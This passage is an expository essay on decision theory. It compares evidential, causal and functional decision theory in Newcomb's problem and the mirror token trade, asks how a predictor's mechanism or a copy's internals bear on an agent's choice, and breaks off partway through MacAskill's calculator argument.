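# When an agent may treat a predictor's or a copy's internals as evidence about its own choice

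## What is the problem, and why does the other system's inner working matter?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when it is uncertain of their outcomes. In most textbook problems, the rest of the world has no connection with how the agent reasons. For example, the chance of rain is the same whether or not the agent decides to pack an umbrella. A smaller family of problems adds a second system whose behaviour matches the agent's. This system may be a predictor, which forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs according to that forecast before the agent chooses. Or it may be a copy, either built from the agent's decision procedure or found to match it. In both cases, the agent's choice carries information about something it does not cause, and philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about what to do with that information.

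Newcomb's problem is the oldest problem of this kind. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

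*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (Nate Soares, 2014) describes the mirror token trade, in which a copy takes the predictor's place. In the ordinary token trade, two players sit in separate rooms, one red and one green. The red player starts with a green token and the green player with a red one. Without communicating, each decides whether to keep the token or give it to the organiser, who passes it to the other player. Players get $200 for a token of their own colour and $100 for one of the other colour.

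| | Other player gives | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives** | $200 each | agent $0, other $300 |
| **Agent keeps** | agent $300, other $0 | $100 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the mirror version, the organiser clones the agent and has it play against its clone. The agent is in a red room and the clone in a green one, so their positions differ slightly. Soares therefore offers a tidier variant in which the agent writes a deterministic program that cannot distinguish red from green, and the program plays a copy of itself. The two outputs must then be the same.

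*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) showed that the two cases have the same structure. In Lewis's version, each prisoner can take a sure thousand dollars, and gets a million if and only if the other prisoner declines his thousand. The other prisoner's choice plays the role of the prediction. It need not come before the agent's choice. It only has to be something that the agent cannot affect and that could be used to predict what the agent does. The payoffs in the token trade divide in the same way. The agent gets a sure $100 for keeping, and a further $200 if the other player gives, whatever the agent does.

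### Three ways of ranking the options

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the expected outcome conditional on performing them:

EDT value of *a* = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, U(outcome) is how much the agent values each outcome, and P(outcome | *a*) is the probability the agent would give that outcome if it learned that it had done *a*. The agent treats its own act as evidence about the outcome and picks the act it would most like to learn it had done.

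Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause, holding fixed whatever they do not cause:

CDT value of *a* = Σ P(outcome | do(*a*)) × U(outcome)

The expression do(*a*), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention. In a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, the intervention sets the act to *a* and removes every arrow that leads into it. The probabilities of the act's effects change accordingly, and everything else keeps the probability it had. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses a population of agents to explain how conditional and interventional expectations differ. The conditional expectation compares people who in fact smoke with people who do not, while the interventional one compares a world where something makes everybody smoke with a world where something makes everybody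 abstain.

Those comparisons can give very different results. In the smoking lesion problem, a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. P(cancer | smoke) is high because smokers tend to have the lesion, but P(cancer | do(smoke)) is the cancer rate in the whole population, since making someone smoke does not give them the lesion.

To apply EDT to Newcomb's problem, we define the match probability R as the agent's probability that the other system's output equals the agent's choice, given that choice. We assume that R is the same for both choices.

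One box: R × $1,000,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

Under EDT, one-boxing has the higher expected value when 2R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, or when R, the probability that the predictor is right, is above 0.5005. If R is 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) gives the derivation. Lewis had already given the general form, in which the match probability must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the sure prize to the uncertain one. EDT and CDT can therefore recommend different choices even when the predictor is barely better than chance. Nozick supposed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take one, and I see no reason in the arithmetic why an EDT agent should not. In the token trade, r is one half, so the threshold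 is 0.75. A perfect copy exceeds it, and for an EDT agent giving is worth $200 and keeping $100.

A CDT agent instead uses the same probability for both options, p, that the opaque box is full, because its choice does not cause the contents. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. This difference does not depend on p or R, so the agent takes both boxes however good the predictor is. In the token trade, let p be the probability that the other player gives. Giving is worth 200p dollars and keeping is worth 300p + 100(1 − p), which is 200p + 100. The CDT agent therefore keeps its token even when the other player is its clone. The clone does the same, so each leaves with $100, when each would have had $200 if both had given.

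Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newest of the three. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent rank the possible outputs of its decision procedure, taking into account every place where that procedure is run or represented. They give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. This link is called a logical dependence. It holds because the same computation determines both outputs, with no causal path from one to the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, there is no such link between their colours. Yudkowsky and Soares use the broader term "subjunctive dependence", which also includes ordinary causal dependence.

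FDT and CDT agents use the same do operation, but an FDT agent intervenes on a variable for the output of its decision procedure, while a CDT agent intervenes on its physical act. If the predictor works from a model of the FDT agent's procedure and is right 99% of the time, the output "one box" is worth an expected $990,000 and "both boxes" an expected $11,000, so the agent takes one box. When the agent plays against its clone, the output "give" means that both give and the agent gets $200, while "keep" means that both keep and it gets $100, so it gives.

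EDT and FDT agree on these two cases but disagree on the smoking lesion, at least when the agent applies EDT in its plain form. The EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, while the FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not compute its decision procedure. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that the craving to smoke is already evidence of the lesion. Once the agent notices the craving, the choice to smoke carries no further information about the lesion, so the craving is said to "screen off" the choice from the lesion.

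Each side has an argument that its opponents find hard to answer. One-boxers point out that they are the ones who leave with a million. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the back of the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, the friend would want the agent to take both. Lewis accepted that this reasoning also applies to copies, and would take the thousand however alike the two prisoners were. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the friend's advice keeps the prediction fixed while the choice varies, which is like imagining a working calculator that displays 3159 while 6288 + 1048 remains 7336. But an FDT agent must reason about what would follow if a fixed function had an output that it does not have, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, thinks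 the theory is wrong and published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

### What the agent would have to know

Every calculation so far started from a stipulated fact, either that the predictor is reliable or that the other system is the agent's copy. An agent in the world would have to find this out, and what it learns may not be enough to support the calculation.

A predictor can be right 99% of the time without any skill. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It would be right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, so an EDT agent who knew this would expect nothing from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, and would take both. The philosopher Isaac Levi made the general point in 1975 that high overall accuracy does not determine the accuracy given each choice. Neal replies that one can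 stipulate equal accuracy for both groups. That fixes the puzzle, but an agent would still need evidence that the stipulation holds.

A predictor's success rate with other people is not automatically the right probability for this agent. Neal holds that in a genuine Newcomb problem, nothing the participant knows should change the probability of a correct prediction, given the choice. He criticises a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger that breaks this condition. The oracle, which is correct in 99% of cases, asks the contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates plainly favour two-boxing, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides anything. The oracle's overall record is unchanged, but what she knows about its method screens off her choice from its prediction, so even a follower of EDT should take both boxes.

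It helps to keep apart three kinds of knowledge that an agent might have about the other system.

- **A track record** is the observed frequency with which the predictor was right or the copy matched, without knowledge of how. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, has the agent watch a thousand games with people like itself, some of whom one-boxed and some of whom two-boxed, all correctly predicted. Leslie (1991) goes further: the agent has played twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as it could at the last moment, and the predictor has never missed.
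- **A view of the mechanism** is knowledge of the internal process by which the predictor reaches its forecast or the copy reaches its choice. The philosophy student has this, and it overturns what the record alone would have suggested.
- **Knowledge of how the copy was made** can support a match before either system has ever acted. The clone in the token trade has no record at all. The agent relies on the cloning having preserved whatever settles the choice.

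Two predictors can have the same record of success but work in ways that call for different conclusions. Sjölander asks which theory would earn more if a policy-maker could instil it in a whole population, say through education. If the predictor looks only at traits such as age and sex, the teaching doesn't change its forecasts, and a population taught CDT earns $1,000 more per person than one taught EDT. If the predictor instead picks up signs of how a person decides, perhaps from eye movements or neural activity, the teaching changes the forecasts too. With Newcomb's payoffs, and agents whose beliefs about the set-up are correct, EDT then earns more if switching from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by more than one in a thousand. The agent cannot tell from a past record of success alone which predictor it faces. However, the comparison concerns what to teach people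 beforehand, and a committed two-boxer can accept all of it and still take both boxes once their contents are fixed.

Knowing that a system is a copy of the agent does not establish how likely the two are to make the same choice. Lewis observed that a replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a scale model or a pattern of bits in a computer, and that some replicas are more reliable than others. Even a poor one may have some predictive power. An agent using FDT also needs to know which things in the world depend on the output of its decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares take that structure as given, and say that deducing it from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

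### What licenses the inference, and where it belongs

The first of two disputes is over what entitles an agent to treat the other system's behaviour as tied to its own choice. In a passage of his original paper that Yudkowsky quotes at length, Nozick asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differs from cases where a gene or a lesion causes both the act and the harm. Many two-boxers answer that it doesn't. Yudkowsky offers a test that a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can accept. Before the predictor makes its forecast, a CDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing, because doing so would cause the box to be full. It would see no point in binding itself against an act that merely indicates a bad gene. The cases therefore differ by CDT's own standards, although a two-boxer can reply that the difference matters only to what an agent should do before the forecast.

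The three theories set different standards for the evidence. Under EDT, a correlation is enough if it still holds given everything else the agent knows. FDT requires a shared computation behind the correlation, and CDT requires a causal path. How the predictor works matters even under CDT. Neal uses CDT to defend two-boxing when the predictor relies on statistics about categories of people, and one-boxing when it simulates the participant's thoughts.

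The other dispute is over which part of the agent should account for the link once the agent has grounds for it. An agent has a world-model, which predicts what would happen given each act, and a decision rule, which uses those predictions to pick an act. Soares blames the failure in the mirror token trade on CDT's way of reasoning about acts, which overwrites the agent's decision but leaves the clone's free to differ, even though the two must be equal. But someone could keep the causal rule and blame the model instead, arguing that a graph that lets two inseparable decisions vary independently was wrong from the start.

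Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, sharply separates the agent's epistemic system, which forms its beliefs and estimates what would follow from each act, from the decision system, which chooses. Hoang then considers a player who believes that the predictor has all the player's data and more, and proves that whether one-boxing is best depends on the player's prior beliefs about the extra data. In this case, the answer depends on what the agent believes about the predictor before it applies any decision rule.

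If the link between an agent's move and its clone's belongs in the agent's world-model, the agent may be unable to learn it. An agent can learn only what its hypothesis space allows, meaning the set of possible worlds to which it can assign some probability. If every world in that set treats the clone's move as independent of the agent's own, the agent could see a thousand matching moves and learn only that its clone tends to give or tends to keep, never that the clone's move is correlated with its own. If the link belongs in the decision rule instead, the agent still needs a way to recognise which systems the rule applies to.

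## What does seeing the mechanism add to a record of correct predictions?

Suppose that half the people who play Newcomb's game are Scottish and half are English, and that 90% of the Scots take one box while only 10% of the English do. A nationality predictor puts the million in the opaque box for every Scot and leaves the box empty for every English player. The philosopher William MacAskill uses a predictor of this kind in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, though without these figures. Among 1,000 players, the results would be:

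| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **500 Scots (box full)** | 450 | 50 |
| **500 English players (box empty)** | 50 | 450 |

The predictor is right about 900 of 1,000 players, and it does equally well with one-boxers and two-boxers because the two groups are the same size.

A reasoning predictor achieves the same record by modeling how the player thinks the problem through. The model is right 90% of the time, whatever the player chooses and wherever she comes from.

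Take a Scottish player who follows EDT and knows only the record. She puts the probability of a full box at 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, and so she takes one. If she now learns that she faces the nationality predictor, only the Scottish row of the table applies to her:

P(full | one box, Scottish) = 450/450 = 1

P(full | both boxes, Scottish) = 50/50 = 1

Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 to her and taking both is worth $1,001,000, so under EDT she should now take both. An English player who learns the same thing expects nothing from one box and $1,000 from both, so he also takes both. If the Scot learns instead that she faces the reasoning predictor, her nationality makes no difference. The probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and she takes one box as before.

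The nationality predictor is no less reliable than it was, since it is still right about 90% of Scots. But she can now work out its forecast from something she already knew about herself, as the philosophy student did on the game show. A known fact F screens off the choice from the prediction exactly when, for every choice that is still possible given F,

P(prediction | choice, F) = P(prediction | F)

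Inspecting a predictor can therefore remove evidence as well as supply it. How much evidence it must remove to change the agent's choice depends on the payoffs. Let the gap be P(full | one box) minus P(full | both boxes), given everything the agent knows. An agent following EDT takes one box whenever the gap is above 0.001, because the gap times $1,000,000 then exceeds $1,000. The record alone gives a gap of 0.8, and full knowledge of the nationality predictor gives a gap of zero. But suppose the Scot thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor models her reasoning after all. Her gap is then about 0.008, eight times the threshold, and she goes back to taking one box. She takes both only if she puts that chance below one in 800.

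Neal extends the case from two nationalities to any number of categories. The player's choice loses all its value as evidence if she knows the categories, which one she belongs to and how the predictor treats each one. If she doesn't know her own category, the match probability is still the one calculated from the record. A foundling who doesn't know whether she is Scottish would treat taking one box as a sign that she is, and her gap would still be 0.8. Such ignorance is hard to imagine for height or place of birth, as Neal says, but easy to imagine for brain volume or a gene variant.

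A player may also know her category without knowing how its members tend to choose. Her own choice is then a small piece of evidence about how they choose. Neal calculates what she should believe when the predictor is right 70% of the time and she starts with no idea of how common one-boxing is in either of two categories. If the categories are equally common, her match probability is still 0.7. If one contains 80% of the population and the other 20%, it is about 0.72 for someone in the larger category and 0.63 for someone in the smaller one. Both figures are high enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

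The foundling's position is awkward for EDT. She knows she would take both boxes if she learned her nationality, whatever it is, yet she takes only one while she doesn't know it. Neal thinks two-boxing is right in all these cases, and cites experiments by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which people cooperated when they were uncertain about another player's move, although they would have defected had they known it, whatever it was. Shafir and Tversky suspected that the same habit explains some one-boxing. A follower of EDT can answer that the foundling has to act on what she knows now, but this won't persuade anyone who thinks her nationality had already settled the matter.

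A player who inspects the reasoning predictor should still put the probability of a match at 0.9, but further facts about herself are less likely to change that estimate. A player with only the record must worry that some fact about her, such as having taken a course in decision theory, puts her among the 10% whom the predictor gets wrong. If she can see that its model already takes such facts into account, she has less reason to worry. She could even rely on a well-tested model in a game that nobody had played before. She must not see the model's output, though, because that would effectively tell her what is in the box.

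### What twenty thousand correct predictions support

The record considered so far covers many people who each played once. Leslie's *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* describes twenty thousand predictions, all correct, about one person who often chose at random.

This record rules out mechanisms that a record across a population cannot. The player's choices varied, so a predictor that relied on his nationality, genes or any other fixed trait would have made the same forecast every time and often been wrong. His habits and first inclinations are also poor explanations, given how he chose. The record rules out luck too, because a predictor that was right 90% of the time would have roughly a 1 in 10^915 chance of getting through twenty thousand games without an error.

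So the forecasts must track the player's last-moment choices, but the record does not show how. Leslie's explanation is that the universe is deterministic and that the predictor, Professor Laplace, has a computer replica of the player that runs faster than the player. The replica would have to include the player's surroundings in immense detail, because trivial stimuli can sway a choice someone tries to make at random. Leslie admits that building one would be extraordinarily hard. Scanning the brain closely enough would seemingly destroy it, and quantum uncertainty and chaos would limit any forecast made from the scan.

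Anyone who really saw such a record of correct predictions might suspect a trick, with somebody filling the opaque box after the choice. A follower of EDT would take only that box either way. A follower of CDT would also take only that box if she gave more than one chance in a thousand to the possibility that her choice causes its contents. If she then inspected the apparatus and found a replica and no trick, she would go back to taking both boxes, while the follower of EDT would still take one.

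Leslie thinks that a genuine replica is reason enough. By choosing, the player makes it certain that the replica chose the same way, although he does not cause it to, and Leslie calls this link "quasi-causation". He extends this to imperfect replicas and compares two computers that are each wrong 8% of the time, one because its electricity supply is irregular and the other because its replica is crude. He sees no significant difference between them for the player's choice. He is right if the player knows only the error rate. If the player has inspected the computer, Leslie may be wrong, because a crude replica can fail in ways that the player can recognise. For example, if the replica leaves out headaches and the player has one, the 92% accuracy rate no longer applies to him. Random faults in the electricity supply give him no similar way to tell that the prediction is less reliable in his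 case.

Leslie also limits quasi-causation in a way that applies to the Scots. Behaviour can quasi-cause other behaviour that has similar causes, but not the causes themselves. If twins share a gene that promotes both smoking and a disease, one twin's smoking may quasi-cause the other to smoke, but not to have the gene. By this standard, a player's choice doesn't quasi-cause a forecast made from her nationality, however good the record.

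### Does introspection screen off the choice anyway?

The Scot's choice stopped being evidence only after she learned about the predictor. According to the tickle defence, a careful agent may not need to learn about the predictor. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a tickle in the left little finger that occurs if and only if the million is in the box. This tickle plays the same role in Newcomb's problem as the craving does in the smoker's case. An EDT agent who has noticed whether she feels the tickle will take both boxes.

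Nobody gets such a tickle in practice, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, the "metatickle", which is knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Whatever allows the predictor to foresee her choice must also influence the choice, and if she is rational, it can do so only through her beliefs and desires. She can learn these by reflection, and they then screen off her choice from the prediction. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the modern form of EDT, argued similarly that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then her act provides no evidence beyond what they already provide.

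Lewis objected that this works only for a fully rational agent who knows her own mind. A less rational agent may be influenced by something besides her beliefs and desires, or may not know how strong they are until she acts, and Lewis thought decision theory should advise her too. Huttegger replies that the purpose is to compare the best versions of the theories, and that real people can't always meet CDT's demands either.

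The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised another objection, about deliberation itself. He supposed that an agent becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently has the higher EDT value, and that the gap shrinks to nothing as she becomes certain of what she will do. While she is undecided, the gap is large and she moves towards one-boxing. As she grows more certain, the gap narrows. When it reaches 0.001, the two acts look equally good and she stops, almost sure that she will take one box. So from many starting points she never reaches two-boxing, contrary to what Eells claimed.

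Huttegger changes one assumption. In his model the gap keeps closing for as long as the agent deliberates, however certain she is, because she keeps learning about her own attitudes. She may start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lean towards taking one box. Once the gap has fallen below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, so she changes her mind and ends up certain that she will take both. Huttegger asks why a rational agent should stop deliberating just because two acts look equally good for the moment, when she still has something to learn.

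This is a fair criticism of Skyrms's model, but Huttegger's model assumes that the gap closes and does not prove it. He accepts that this assumption can fail, for instance when the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. She then has to regard her choice as partly caused by something other than her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. In Huttegger's terms, she does not act with integrity, and she may end up taking one box.

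The kind of record a player has seen partly determines which of these agents she resembles. In an experiment that Neal describes, Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a program had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their choice, and that 92% of people who took one box had found the larger prize, compared with 17% of those who took both. No such program existed, but 65% of the participants took one box. The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested that they may have thought the program detected their initial inclinations. If so, anyone who noticed her own inclination should have taken both boxes, even according to EDT. Neal agrees that this follows but sees little reason to think the participants believed the program worked that way.

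The tickle defence is weaker against Leslie's record, because the professor was right even when the player tried to choose at random. The player could not have learned what the professor had foreseen by noticing an inclination. The reasoning predictor is an intermediate case. If its model uses only beliefs and desires that the player can examine for herself, she may be able to anticipate its forecast before she acts, and her choice will then give her no more evidence than nationality gave the Scot. Its match of 0.9 lasts only while the model captures something she has not yet worked out.

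### How much more must the predictor know?

Hoang states this condition mathematically. His player believes that the predictor has all her data and more, starts from the same prior beliefs as she does, and reasons by Bayes' rule. The predictor uses its data to calculate a probability ω that she will take one box, then fills the opaque box with probability ω. She does not know ω. Let p be her own probability that she will take one box, and let σ² be the variance of ω under her beliefs, which measures how far she expects the extra data to move the predictor away from p.

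If she learned ω she would adopt it as her own probability, because the predictor knows everything she knows. So the average of ω, as she sees it, must be p. If she takes one box, that is evidence that ω was high, and if she takes both, that it was low. Working this through gives:

P(full | one box) = p + σ²/p

P(full | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The gap between them is σ²/(p(1 − p)), and taking one box is best by EDT's standard if and only if the gap is at least as large as the ratio of the sure prize to the uncertain one. The denominator is the variance of the player's choice, counting one box as 1 and both as 0, so the gap is the share of her uncertainty about that choice that she expects the predictor's extra data to remove. She should take both boxes if the predictor has no extra data, since the share is then zero, and one box if she expects the data to leave the predictor almost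 certain, since the share is then close to one.

Extra data that will settle the choice are enough to make one-boxing best, but at the usual stakes much weaker data are also enough, because the share only has to reach 0.001. Suppose that p is one half and the player expects the extra data to move the predictor to either 52% or 48%. The share is then 0.0016, and she should take one box, even though the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. If she expects the data to move it only to 51% or 49%, the share is 0.0004 and she should take both. Near-certainty is necessary only when the sure prize is nearly as large as the uncertain one.

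The foundling fits this model. If the predictor knows her nationality and she does not, ω is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the share is 0.64. The gap was 0.8 before because the nationality predictor fills the box for every Scot, while Hoang's fills it for nine in ten Scots. The informed Scot is outside the theorem, since she knows everything the predictor knows. Hoang notes that two-boxing is best for a player in her position as long as any remaining randomness in filling the box is independent of her choice.

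Most real cases fall between these two, with the player and the predictor each knowing things the other does not. Hoang expects the same pattern to hold there but has not proved it. The theorem also compares conditional expectations, as EDT does, so a follower of CDT could accept every step of its proof and still take both boxes.

### Does functional decision theory change its advice at an arbitrary point?

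The nationality predictor and the reasoning predictor differ under EDT only in what the player can work out about their forecasts. FDT distinguishes them by whether they run or represent her decision procedure, and the nationality predictor does neither because it just looks up her nationality.

MacAskill thinks this leaves FDT with the wrong answer in most Newcomb problems. A predictor might rely on the player's nationality or past actions. It might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle not to pick the box up. None of these methods involves anything like running the player's decision procedure, so FDT would treat the link between prediction and choice as mere correlation and take both boxes. Yet one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was supposed to be a large part of the case for FDT.

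MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice must change at an arbitrary point. In his first case, a physical process S, like the lesion in the smoking case, inclines people to one-box and also causes money to be in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If instead an agent looks at S, sees that it will make the player one-box, and fills the box, MacAskill presumes that FDT would recommend taking one box, because somebody is now making a prediction. He asks why adding the agent should matter, when it might be very unsophisticated or only half understand what it is doing. In a second version, there is no extra agent, and S itself becomes more like a predictor in tiny steps. FDT's advice must switch from two boxes to one at one of these steps, and he finds it very implausible that so small a physical change could alter what it is rational to do.

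MacAskill credits Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, with suggesting that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing against the weaker predictors. Demski separates evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, in which the prediction depends on the output of the player's procedure. A problem can be one type without being the other, and FDT needs to recommend one-boxing only in functional problems. MacAskill replies that FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

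The Scottish player's case is a reason to doubt that answer. One-boxing has its usual appeal while she knows only the record, but loses it once she learns that the box is full for every Scot. Even under EDT, she should then take both boxes. So the intuition does depend on how the predictor works, at least for a player who can apply the mechanism to herself. MacAskill's objection is stronger for the foundling, who knows the mechanism but not her nationality. She should take one box under EDT and both under FDT, so anyone who thinks she should take one has a reason to reject FDT. Demski's distinction classes her problem as evidential but not functional, which describes the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

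Another reply is that the player should ask whether the predictor uses features that she controls. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a defence of a modified FDT, applies this test to the whole range of predictors. If the predictor goes by nationality, she takes both boxes, because her way of deciding does not determine her nationality. A Scot who still takes one box has mistaken a crude predictor for a clever one. If the predictor is a shrewd human relying on gut sense, the link between her decision and the prediction is real but weak, and she will usually take both boxes and be correctly predicted. If the predictor fully simulates her reasoning, she takes one. On this account the change in advice is not arbitrary, because it comes where there is a link that she can find, check and gain by acting on.

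A two-boxer will object that when the player chooses, she controls nothing that the predictor used, since her state of mind at the examination is as much in the past as her birthplace. The reply needs a different sense of control, in which she controls whatever would have been different if her procedure had given a different output. That is FDT's own notion of dependence, so the reply can't persuade anyone who rejects it. But the reply does answer the charge of arbitrariness, at least where it is clear whether the forecast depends on the procedure. It also suggests that the detour through an agent need not matter. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, argues that MacAskill misdescribes FDT's advice in that case. If the agent merely checks for S, as one might check a passport, the forecast depends on a cause of the player's decision and not on her procedure, and FDT should recommend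 taking both boxes with or without the agent. If the agent has to work out how someone with S would reason, it has begun to represent the procedure.

This leaves the series of tiny steps. Any rule that picks the best option will switch options at some point as its inputs change. A traveller who prefers the cheaper of two similar hotels will change hotels when the other becomes slightly cheaper. At that point the hotels are almost equally good, so the switch makes little difference. But if dependence on a procedure is all or nothing, then under FDT, with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, a single step takes one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $799,000 better. The comparison with hotels therefore helps FDT only if dependence comes in degrees.

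A player who is unsure whether the predictor represents her procedure can weigh the possibilities, and her estimate of what one-boxing is worth will then rise smoothly with her confidence. This accounts for uncertainty about the mechanism, but not for a series in which she knows every detail of each step. In such a series, the value of one-boxing might still change gradually if the forecast depended partly on her procedure. In Demski's example, a tenth of Scots read a fairy tale as children that influenced their decision to two-box. If one of these readers had decided differently, the others might have too, and the proportion of Scots who one-box would have been slightly higher. A predictor that bases its forecast on such proportions would therefore depend slightly on her way of deciding, though perhaps too slightly to change its forecast.

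MacAskill's objection therefore holds against a version of FDT in which dependence is all or nothing. A version that allows degrees of dependence could escape it, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not supply one. It would need an account of when, and how far, another process runs or represents the agent's procedure, and MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about this even for two pocket calculators.

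## When does another system run the same decision procedure as the agent?

An FDT agent gives away its token if it thinks the other player runs the same decision procedure as it does, and keeps the token if it thinks the other player merely resembles it. It therefore needs a way to tell these cases apart. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein treat an agent's choice as linked to the output of any system that runs the "same (or a very similar) algorithm", but concede that nobody has a full theory of what makes two algorithms similar.

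Two of Soares and Levinstein's examples show how much this leaves open. In one, Death has predicted where a traveller will be tomorrow and plans to meet her there. He may know nothing about how she thinks and simply look her up in an appointment book. If she considers the book reliable, Soares and Levinstein count its entry as dependent on her decision procedure, because it reads "Damascus" as a result of her procedure outputting "stay". In the other, a predictor goes only by eye colour, much like the nationality predictor, and they do not count its prediction as dependent on the agent's procedure. The book and the eye-colour predictor can be equally reliable, so the difference must lie in how they work.

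### Four standards of sameness

Suppose an inspector may examine the internals of both players in the token trade before they move, and must decide whether they run the same decision procedure.

Under the strictest standard, the inspector must find the same program, character for character, on two working machines that receive the same input and use no random numbers. This guarantees that their outputs match. But the standard also rejects pairs whose outputs are just as certain to match. Suppose an agent is written in C, and its twin is written in a language that differs from C only in swapping the roles of capital and small letters. Every letter of their code differs, yet they always do the same thing. Soares's clone also fails the standard, only because it sits in a green room and the agent sits in a red one.

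A looser standard treats two programs as the same if they return the same output for every possible input, even if they work differently, as two sorting methods can. If there are only a few possible inputs, the inspector can try them all. Otherwise she needs a proof, and no general method finds one for every pair of equivalent programs. Without a proof, she can look for inputs for which the two programs' outputs differ, and become more confident as she fails to find any.

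Even a proof that two players compute the same function might not help them. If a program keeps its token in a red room and gives it away in a green one, it computes the same function as its copy. But when the two play each other from different rooms, the player in the red room leaves with $300 and the player in the green room leaves with nothing. Requiring the same function also rules out two players who agree about tokens and differ only about what to have for dinner.

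Two players can produce the same output on this one decision without running the same decision procedure, so the inspector can't rely on matching outputs alone. A machine that gives its token to everybody matches any agent that gives, but it would have given its token whatever the agent did. The agent also can't use this standard while it is deciding, because it would need to know the choice it has yet to make.

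In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a paradox in which an agent's twin, psychologically identical to it until the prisoner's dilemma began, defects. If the agent also defects, the two ran the same procedure, so FDT recommends cooperating. If the agent cooperates, they ran different procedures, so FDT recommends defecting. The paradox arises only if the outputs determine whether the procedures were the same. If the inspector establishes beforehand, from the code and the input, that they are the same, then the twin's defection shows what the shared procedure outputs, and the agent will defect too. A defender of FDT can criticise that procedure without contradiction. If identical psychology leaves the choice partly to chance, there was only ever a probability that the two choices would match.

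The loosest standard requires shared reasoning that makes one output informative about the other. The inspector looks for steps that both players go through to reach this decision, and asks whether learning one player's move would change her estimate of the other's. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues for relying on such correlations. Two real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory and will do so differently, so they don't strictly run the same algorithm. But their choices are correlated because both are trying to follow the same ideal.

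Suppose each player does what the ideal recommends with probability 0.95, independently of the other, and the agent thinks the ideal is equally likely to recommend giving or keeping. The probability that their choices match is then 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, well above the 0.75 that EDT requires in the token trade. An FDT agent that intervenes only on its own approximation doesn't change the other player's, so it keeps its token. It would give only if it thought the two approximations were more likely than not to be exactly the same, and there are far too many possible approximations for that to be likely.

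The 0.905 figure holds only while the agent doesn't know what the ideal recommends. Once it knows, its choice provides no further evidence about the other player's, and EDT also recommends keeping.

This standard gives wrong answers if the inspector checks only whether outputs are informative and ignores the reasoning behind them. If a gene inclines people to take both boxes, their choices are informative about the forecast of a predictor that tests for the gene. Restricting the standard to algorithms doesn't help, as Bentham's Bulldog shows with a variant of the smoking lesion. In this variant, an algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion, and if so, it damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Smoking is then informative about that algorithm's output, so an agent using this standard should not smoke. FDT's defenders object to EDT because it has the same implication.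 Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity that ignores irrelevant likenesses, such as making similar jokes, and also ignores how strongly the decisions are correlated, but doubts that such a measure exists.

### The calculator argument

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that no standard could work, because there is no fact for it to capture. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

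1. FDT's advice depends on whether another physical system runs the agent's algorithm, or one suitably related to it.
2. Which algorithm a physical system runs depends on how one interprets its inputs and outputs.
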